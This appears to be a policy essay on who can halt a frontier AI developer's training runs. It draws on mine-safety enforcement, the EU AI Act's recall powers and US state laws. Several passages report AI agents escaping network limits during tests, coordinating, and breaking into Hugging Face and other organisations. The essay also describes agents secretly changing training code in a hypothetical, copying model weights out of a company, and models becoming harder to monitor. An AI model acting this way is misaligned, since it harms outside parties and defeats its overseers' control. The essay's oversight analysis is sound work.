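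The sanction finally had some effect. MSHA issued pattern-of-violations notices to two Louisiana operations, the Weeks Island salt mine in December 2022 and Atalco's Gramercy operation in July 2023. By January 2025, the Department of Labor had counted 96 further withdrawal orders at Weeks Island and 106 at Gramercy. But such notices are still rare. Aggregates and Mining Today's *MSHA Sees Spike in Pattern of Violations Offenders* (2024) noted that MSHA had issued none for more than eight years before the one at Weeks Island. In 2024, a West Virginia mine met the initial criteria, but officials decided against a notice after considering mitigating circumstances.

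No mine met the criteria for a pattern of violations notice in the year to September 2026, and none has received one for three years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026). Mines may have become safer. In early 2025, MSHA reported that serious violations at the 200 mines with the most of them had fallen by 15% in two years. But weaker inspection could also reduce the number of recorded violations, and *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, describes understaffing and funding cuts at the agency.

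### Who should be able to stop an AI developer

Speed is the obvious reason to give an AI inspector the power to act alone. If an agent starts copying a two-terabyte file of model weights out of the company over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, it will finish in about 27 minutes, before a lawyer could draft a petition. The inspector on site is also more likely than someone at headquarters to know which system the agent is using and how to cut it off.

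Upper Big Branch provides another reason. Inspectors used their own powers dozens of times in a year, while the pattern sanction, which needed approval from above, had gone 32 years without taking effect. The comparison is a little unfair, because the pattern sanction was much harsher and officials had reason to be careful with it. But many of the obstacles to imposing it had little to do with the danger at a particular mine.

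There are also good arguments against letting a single inspector stop work. The inspector may be wrong, or may halt work that another inspector would allow at a rival company. Wills worries that officials will come to defer to a company's experts. That risk is more serious when one person decides, and the company's executives will also know whom to pressure.

Halting training by mistake would be expensive, though perhaps less than one might expect. The fictional developer with 100,000 research chips would lose 4.8 million chip-hours in a 48-hour halt, worth $9.6 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the halt would prevent a $5 billion disaster, it is worth that amount when the chance of the disaster is above about 0.2%. The cost would be higher if the delay let a competitor get ahead, and ten false alarms a year would cost $96 million and stop work for 20 days.

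A reasonable compromise is to let an inspector order a 48-hour halt that lapses unless a senior official confirms it. The agency would need someone on call at night and at weekends, because a halt ordered on a Friday evening might otherwise expire before anyone had reviewed it.

Existing safety laws differ on who can stop work. California lets its workplace safety inspectors prohibit the use of dangerous equipment on the spot, and an employer who objects can get a hearing within 24 hours. Under one provision of the West Virginia Code, the director of the state's mine safety office decides whether a danger exists and, if it does, orders people out. For AI, California's approach seems better when an agent is already copying weights, and West Virginia's seems better when an inspector is worried about a training run that has weeks left.

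Senior officials can end a temporary order by doing nothing, so they should have to give written reasons for letting one expire, with copies to the inspector and the company's board. For a narrow measure that causes little disruption, such as removing an agent's access to model weights, the order could instead stand until a senior official cancels it.

The law should also make it easy to tell when an inspector may act. An "imminent danger" standard would lead to the same arguments the mine commission had in 1991, and it would exclude chronic problems such as poor security. The inspector's power could instead depend on a short list of observable events: an agent is moving weights outside the company, someone has switched off the logs, or a deadline in a written finding has passed. If the fictional developer missed its 48-hour deadline, the inspector could cut off the unmonitored agents' access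 instead of referring the matter to agency leadership.

Repeated orders need a different response, as Massey's record shows. If an inspector issued three justified orders to a developer within 90 days, the agency's leaders could be required to decide within two weeks whether to impose a broader restriction. Each order should count from the day the inspector issues it, even if the company appeals, and there should be no cap on how many companies the leaders can restrict. To have the restriction lifted, the developer should have to pass a full inspection and then a second, unannounced one several months later, because one good quarter was enough to keep Upper Big Branch off the list.

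## What an order to halt a training run would have to say

Stopping a training run is easy, because engineers can resume it later from a checkpoint. A developer that saves one every hour loses at most an hour of computation, even if the run stops without warning. Deciding what else has to stop is harder, because the developer still has its checkpoints, agents and chips after the run halts.

### The cost of a halt

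Suppose the fictional developer leaves all 100,000 of its research chips idle. In *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current rent for an H100, a common AI chip. That puts the current rent at about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 100,000 chips at $1.90 an hour | $4.6 million |
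| Idle staff | 500 people at $1 million a year each, with nothing else to do | $1.4 million |
| Electricity saved | 140 megawatts at $70 per megawatt-hour | −$0.2 million |
| Total | | $5.8 million |

On these assumptions, a two-week halt costs about $80 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because the engineers would turn to other work and the company could use many of the chips to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to improve its models from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

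The loss of competitive position could be much larger. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would lose $1 billion if a two-week delay reduced that revenue by 2%. Nobody can reliably estimate that percentage in advance, so a company fighting an order could claim almost any number.

OpenAI has halted training voluntarily at least twice. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models the company planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued. The company mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access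 in September, and announced on 23 October that it had resumed.

### What the order has to cover

The agency first has to decide which kinds of runs to stop. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens behavior that scores well. In automated research, agents run experiments to find better ways of training models. If the agency stops only one of these, the company can put more effort into the others.

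A company ordered to stop only pretraining could still try to make a model it already had much more capable through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

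Automated research can shorten the delay that a halt causes. Suppose a run has 60 days left when the agency halts it for 30 days, and during the halt the company's AI agents find a method that needs 20% less computation. The rest of the run then takes 48 days instead of 60, so the halt delays the model by only 18 days.

Deciding which research to halt is difficult, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors restricting some harmless work over missing work that speeds up AI progress, and would ignore activities that use very little computing power. That approach seems right for a short halt. The order could cover all work on the affected model and list the exceptions.

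The order needs a separate clause for agents. During reinforcement learning, many copies of the model carry out tasks while other software adjusts the weights, and engineers can stop the adjustments without stopping the copies. After its July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume.

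The order must also say what the company may do with its checkpoints. A complete ban on using them would prolong the halt, since engineers have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. But a company that can use the latest checkpoint for ordinary programming has little reason to fix the problem quickly. OpenAI's second pause seems to have covered internal use as well as training, because KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed together.

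If the company rents its chips, the order should also require the cloud provider to refuse large new jobs from the company and its affiliates, and to preserve their checkpoints and logs. The provider should not cut the company off altogether, because that could shut down services that hospitals and other customers rely on.

An inspector needs a record of every job to check compliance. Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep a database of each job's chip-hours, user, model and purpose. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors.

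For the fictional developer, 6% is 6,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days on all 100,000 chips and about 16 months on 6,000. The company could not hide a run of that size during a short halt, but it could hide a good deal of reinforcement learning on an existing checkpoint, because 6,000 chips provide two million chip-hours in two weeks. The inspector would therefore have to watch the checkpoints as well as the chips.

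The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown one way to end a halt. During one of its cybersecurity tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made the changes and could resume most testing. The conditions for resuming were public in advance, but AISI itself decided whether it had met them, a check that an order should assign to the inspector.

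Suppose that the fictional developer finally connects its stray research tool to the monitor and discovers that agents have been changing the training code of its newest model without approval. The inspector orders a 48-hour halt, and the agency replaces it with an order like this:

| Term | Draft order |
|---|---|
| Runs | Stop reinforcement learning on the new model and every run that starts from one of its checkpoints. Pretraining of other models may continue if no agent can change the code. |
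| Checkpoints | Keep them all. The safety team may test them on isolated machines, and nobody may use them for anything else. |
| Agents | Stop every agent that uses the new model within one hour. Agents using older models may not design or start training experiments. |
| Cloud providers | Refuse any new job above 1,000 chips unless the inspector approves it. Preserve all data and keep customer services running. |
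| Checking | Give the inspector live access to the job records, the log of who opens each checkpoint and the data centre's electricity readings. |
| End | The company lists every unapproved change and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the first one. The inspector has three days to check the list. The order lapses after 14 days unless the agency's head renews it with written reasons. |

Going back to an older checkpoint might lose the company several weeks of computation, which could easily be a bigger loss than the halt itself. The agency should therefore require it only when engineers cannot tell what the changes did to the model.

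### What evidence could justify a halt

Training compute is a poor guide to danger, though it is attractive as a trigger because officials can estimate it before a run begins. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). US legislators have often used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and the fictional developer could reach that threshold in a month.

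backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries that smaller clusters nobody monitors may soon be able to produce dangerous models. Someone replied that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, a threshold at that level would miss many capable models. It remains useful for deciding which companies need an inspector, though it says too little about a particular run to justify stopping it.

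OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan finds loss excellent for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits as one measure among several, but warn that companies could game them. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss.

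Tests of what a model can do are more relevant, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Better access does not entirely solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The text a model writes while reasoning through a problem is becoming less reliable evidence too, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

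Observable events, such as a switched-off log or an agent entering a system without permission, are usually better evidence than forecasts. Each shows that the company has lost some control over its models or can no longer tell whether it has control, though none proves that a catastrophe is coming. One such event should be enough for a 48-hour halt. To keep a run stopped for weeks, the agency should also have to show that the fault is still there and that a narrower measure, such as a partial hold on the agents' tools, would not contain it.

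Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking over time how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. If the amount of research done by AI rose quickly while oversight got worse, an agency would have a good argument for a cap. It would have a weaker argument for halting a particular run, because the measurements would not show what was wrong with that run.

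### The OpenAI incident of May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past the limits on their network access. They eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, and four other services that Fortune (2026) did not name. No human directed the individual steps.

According to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access in May, but the company did not realise until an audit in July that its agents had been working together and had attacked outsiders. The July dates in the table come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The right-hand column shows the strongest measure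 an inspector could reasonably have defended with the facts available at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI knew | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May | Some agents had communicated and used the internet without permission | A finding, with seven days to explain the traffic and 30 days to monitor every run that uses tools |
| 8–13 July | Nothing about the attack, which was under way | None, unless somebody noticed it |
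| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a breach, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | A request to check OpenAI's own logs for a connection |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity | A 48-hour stop on the tests involved, and an order to preserve the logs |
| 20 July | Its own agents were responsible | A referral and an agency stop order covering all work that gave those models tools |
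| 7 August | Its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities | An agency hold on larger runs until the new controls worked |

A stop order in May would have been hard to defend. Large computer networks produce a lot of odd traffic, and an agency that halted training over every unexplained connection would soon lose in court. A finding would have been much less disruptive and could have made a real difference. OpenAI then concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test or training run that used tools. If an inspector had issued the finding on 31 May and OpenAI had met the 30-day deadline, the missing coverage would have been in place about a week before the main attack began.

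The monitoring might still have failed to raise the alarm. But Forlini quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company would have had to supply the computing power for the monitoring, which OpenAI now estimates at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI also rebuilt the service that the agents had misused, but the unauthorised communication returned within days of the tests restarting. An inspector who learned of this should have referred the matter to agency leadership at once, with a draft order to cut off internet access in those tests. The first occurrence could have been an oddity, but its return after a repair showed that the company did not understand the cause.

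An on-site inspector could easily have missed all of this. OpenAI's engineers had full access and knew the systems far better than any official would, yet they needed two months to see what the May traffic meant. But an inspector, unlike the engineers, would have had no research to finish and could have kept asking about the unexplained traffic until somebody answered.

The order would have had to name tests of models as well as training, because much of the activity took place in those tests. If it had stopped only training, the agents could have continued while the training cluster stood idle.

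By late July, OpenAI was already stopping work voluntarily. An agency order would still have made a difference, because OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided whether it had met them.

Investigators can establish some facts quickly during a halt. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and produced a detailed account of what the agents had done, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Finding out why the models behaved that way takes longer. For that, according to METR's list, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, outsiders would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data. A halt order should require the company to preserve all of this and make it available. The halt need not last until investigators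 know the full cause, since they may never be certain of it.

### A stop authority based on a contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues want outsiders to have the power to stop an AI developer before any legislature acts. Their source of authority is a contract. A developer would agree to admit an independent team with the same access as employees, and the contract would let the team halt a short, published list of actions:

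- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software

A team member with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, and finally to a new independent body. Each step would have a time limit, though the proposal does not give its length. The person with the stop authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. All participating developers would pay into a common fund run by the independent body, so that no company directly paid the people checking it.

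The paper leaves most of the detailed rules for later but lists what they should cover, including the evidence needed for a stop, how long it can last, a fast appeal, and a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. The body would publish every override with a name and a reason. It would also record and review decisions not to act, which is a good idea given how long MSHA left its pattern sanction unused.

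This goes further than METR's terms at Anthropic, which include no authority to stop work and no set path for escalating a concern. The list of actions is weaker because it covers starting a run but not halting one already under way, and its first trigger is computing power. The third item comes closest to covering the July incident, but OpenAI never decided to let its agents out, so the team would have had no decision to block. The contract should also allow the team to stop work when it finds that agents have left their environment, whether or not anyone allowed them to.

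A contract also works badly in a serious dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company ordered to halt years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and they expect that lasting oversight will need a law. They point out that US bank supervision began similarly. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined its member banks and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because a bank needed the clearing house to do business. AI developers have no equivalent body, unless the companies that rent them chips agree to act as one.

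### Rivals, false alarms and restarting

The objection that rivals would carry on applies even more strongly to a full halt than to a partial hold. Employees of the leading companies take this objection seriously. Clark reports that about 1,337 of them signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

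The objection is strongest against long halts. OpenAI lost at least two weeks of reinforcement learning in the summer and still released Astra later, so a company can halt briefly without losing its place at the frontier. The objection is also weaker when rivals have the same fault, as they often do. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An agency that found a fault at one developer could require all the others to run the same search within a week, and any with the same fault would have to stop and fix it too.

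Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a contractual power to stop training should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. That protects the first company to volunteer, but a few reluctant companies could keep the power from ever taking effect.

The cost of false alarms depends on how much each one halts. Suppose the fictional developer's agents run 40,000 sessions a month and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alarm in one session out of 10,000, or four times a month. If each false alarm stops the whole research cluster for 12 hours, the idle chips cost about $9 million a month. Stopping only the job in question, on 500 chips, would cost less than $50,000. OpenAI now uses the second approach. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't,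 the company expects them to pause the activity. An inspector could enforce that rule and order a wider halt only when the problem has spread or nobody can tell how far it goes.

There is still no agreed test for when it is safe to resume training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes how risks now emerge during development and how practices for managing them have not kept up. AISI hopes to work with companies on better practices, which could later become formal standards.

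An agency that has stopped a run over a specific fault can use a narrow test instead of a general one, like the test for closing the finding on unmonitored agents. Passing a narrow test has limited value, though. OpenAI spent August strengthening the isolation of its research systems, but another model still reached the internet in September.

A fault in the model itself is much harder to test for. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August to gather "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended, but it did not say how much would be enough. An agency in that position would have to judge that for itself. It could let the run continue in stages of, say, one week, with the inspector testing each new checkpoint before the next stage began. If the model started behaving badly, the company would lose a week of training, and the agency would have much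 better evidence for a longer halt.

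## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, has no clear power to halt a training run, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a developer to take a model off the European market. This power comes from the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. It places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that US legislators have often used. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

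### From an alert to a recall

| Article | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | A scientific panel alerts the AI Office | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model meets the test for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It needs them to check whether the provider is complying |
| 92 | The AI Office or its experts evaluate the model | The information was not enough, or the office is investigating a systemic risk |
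| 93 | The Commission requests that the provider comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; a request to mitigate a risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | The Commission fines the provider | The provider broke its duties or refused a request under Articles 91 to 93, intentionally or through negligence |

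The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. One of them, Hjalmar Wijk, helped investigate OpenAI's agents on the company's premises. An alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and a justification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert places no duty on the company, but it gives the Commission a reason to use its other powers, which the Commission can also use without an alert.

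The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets evaluators have a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for their tests. But the access is for evaluating a particular model, and nothing in Articles 90 to 93 lets officials enter a company's offices. The evaluators would see much of what an on-site inspector sees, but only while the evaluation lasted.

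The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using Article 91, 92 or 93, but it does not have to. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with the formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough.

During the Article 93 dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model may offer to mitigate the risk. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles a consent order. If the provider breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

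### What a "request" amounts to

Articles 91, 92 and 93 all use the verb "request", but only Articles 91 and 92 go on to require the provider to supply what the Commission asked for. The European Commission's *Article 93* says that the Commission "may request providers to" take measures. A provider has to obey mainly because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine one that does not. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Article 93 power as a power to require specific actions, which is fair as long as the fine is large enough to matter.

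The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, that is $1.5 billion. If the model earned $6 billion a year in Europe, the fine would equal about three months of those sales, so a company expecting a long dispute might prefer to keep selling. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine the company again. The limitation rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) mention periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as a company refused to comply, but Article 101 provides only for fines.

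Under Article 93 as written, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but it could ask for a recall without one. A court would probably not uphold such a request very often, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall is hard to defend if a milder measure would have worked.

The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 that amended the AI Act, appears not to have changed this sequence. The Commission's procedural rules, adopted 12 days after the date of the Omnibus, rely on the same powers under the same article numbers.

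### Research and internal use

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the provider places it on the market, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus kept this exemption. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A model that a company used only in its San Francisco offices would therefore not be placed on the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

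There is, however, a reasonable argument that the AI Act covers some unreleased models. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run, and count the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. On that reading, Article 55 would cover an improved internal version of a model already on sale in Europe, but it would be much harder to apply to an entirely new model that the company had not released.

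The break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests have brought this into dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the exemption puts testing outside the Commission's powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

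The lawyers have the stronger argument for an unreleased model. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models that escaped at OpenAI included its flagship, Sol, and the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the argument is much weaker. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face was not part of a simulation. This exclusion helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act defines such testing as a trial deliberately held outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its tests to stay inside one.

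The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers more of the period before release. Most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to check for systemic risks at chosen points during development, for instance when they increase training compute or let more people use the model. They also agree to guard against theft of the weights, including by the model itself, and to send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the code cannot extend the Act's scope. A signatory that broke a promise about an unreleased model could argue that the Act never applied to that model, and only a court could settle the point.

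Even on the widest reading, the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covers only its availability on the market. To stop a training run, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first and then present the halt as a measure to mitigate a systemic risk. It would then have to rely on the threat of a fine to stop computers that are probably in the United States.

### The provider's procedural rights

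The Act applies safeguards from EU product-safety law to measures under Article 93. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure and allow the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

The safeguards before a fine are stronger. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. It can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before the deadline passes, and it may ignore late answers. The procedural rules do not provide for an oral hearing.

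The company can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. Its staff get the documents cited in those findings, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted file. This is a sensible way to protect rivals' secrets, but the engineers who could best explain a disputed test result may not be allowed to read all of it.

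A company can challenge a decision before the EU's Court of Justice, starting in its lower court, the General Court. The company normally has two months to file. Filing does not suspend the decision, but a judge can suspend it if the company has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Financial loss seldom qualifies. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It has not yet ruled on whether a company can challenge an Article 93 request itself, but a company probably can, since refusing one can lead to a fine.

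### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, the Commission depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now fine a company solely for refusing such access. In late July, the AI Office unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people.

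The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* considers that title misleading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores such a request gets another one, and only then risks a fine.

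On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, but the Commission has announced no alert from it.

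By then the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the same day. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November it asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the rules are fully enforced, up to and including fines and removal from the market, and that the EU can verify companies' claims.

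Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any request under Article 93.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator facing real doubt about its jurisdiction. But OpenAI finished its security overhaul and resumed training in October, while the Commission was still collecting documents.

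### How long a recall would take

Suppose the fictional developer sells a model in Europe and also uses it for its own agents, and some of those agents break into a Belgian hospital's network. The scientific panel votes to send an alert. The table shows two estimates of how many days each step would take, one if everyone hurried and one if the Commission worked at roughly its usual pace.

| Step | Hurried | Usual pace |
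|---|---|---|
| The panel votes, and the Commission informs the AI Board of member states | 3 | 14 |
| The Commission requests information and studies the reply | 14 | 60 |
| The AI Office gets access and evaluates the model | 21 | 75 |
| The Commission holds a dialogue and hears the company on the proposed recall | 14 | 45 |
| The company has to carry out the recall | 7 | 30 |
| Total | 59 | 224 |

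The 60 days for information may be too short, because the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic 58 days after dpa-AFX's report. The evaluation is the hardest step to predict because the AI Office has not yet announced one. A dialogue could end the case early if the company offered a commitment that the Commission accepted.

On these estimates, the recall would take effect after two to seven months if the company obeyed. If it refused, the Commission would have to open proceedings, send preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days and decide on a fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. At that speed, the Commission would fine the fictional developer about two years and seven months after the alert.

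The procedural rules provide a much faster route. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The rules use the word "order" for this power. With the evidence from the hospital, officials might manage this in a week or two.

A company would have good grounds to contest such an order. The Commission wrote this power into an implementing regulation, which is supposed to fill in the details of the Act, not add to it. Articles 90 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim measures. Article 101 does not list defying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to prove the underlying breach to impose one. The regulation sets no limit on how long the measure can last. Even if the order survived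 a challenge, the company could comply by cutting off its European customers while the agents that broke into the hospital kept running in the company's own data centre.

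## US state and federal powers, enacted and proposed

The AI safety laws that US states have passed so far mostly give officials information about developers and the right to seek fines afterwards. Proposals in California and Congress go much further, and some would let a single official shut down a model before a court has reviewed the evidence.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their main duties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, are to publish and implement a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports.

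The developer decides what goes into the framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the state gets some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. But SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to issue orders in response.

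The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so the fictional developer that promised to monitor all its agents and missed 2,000 sessions would be in violation. A court might count that as one violation or as many. If it counted one, the maximum penalty would equal the estimated cost to the company of about four hours of a full halt, at $5.8 million a day.

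SB 53 does not provide for an injunction, and no official can use it to delay a release or halt a training run. The Attorney General could try California's unfair competition law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices, but a judge would decide whether a broken promise about monitoring justified an injunction.

The summer's incidents also exposed a gap in the reporting duty. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute whether an incident meets those conditions for much longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting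 it.

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53's first year, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and lets government bodies check their claims. This was a sensible start when officials knew little about frontier AI development, but it leaves the state unable to act when a check turns up something alarming.

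### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended version is close to SB 53. The main differences are that a large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours and that the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

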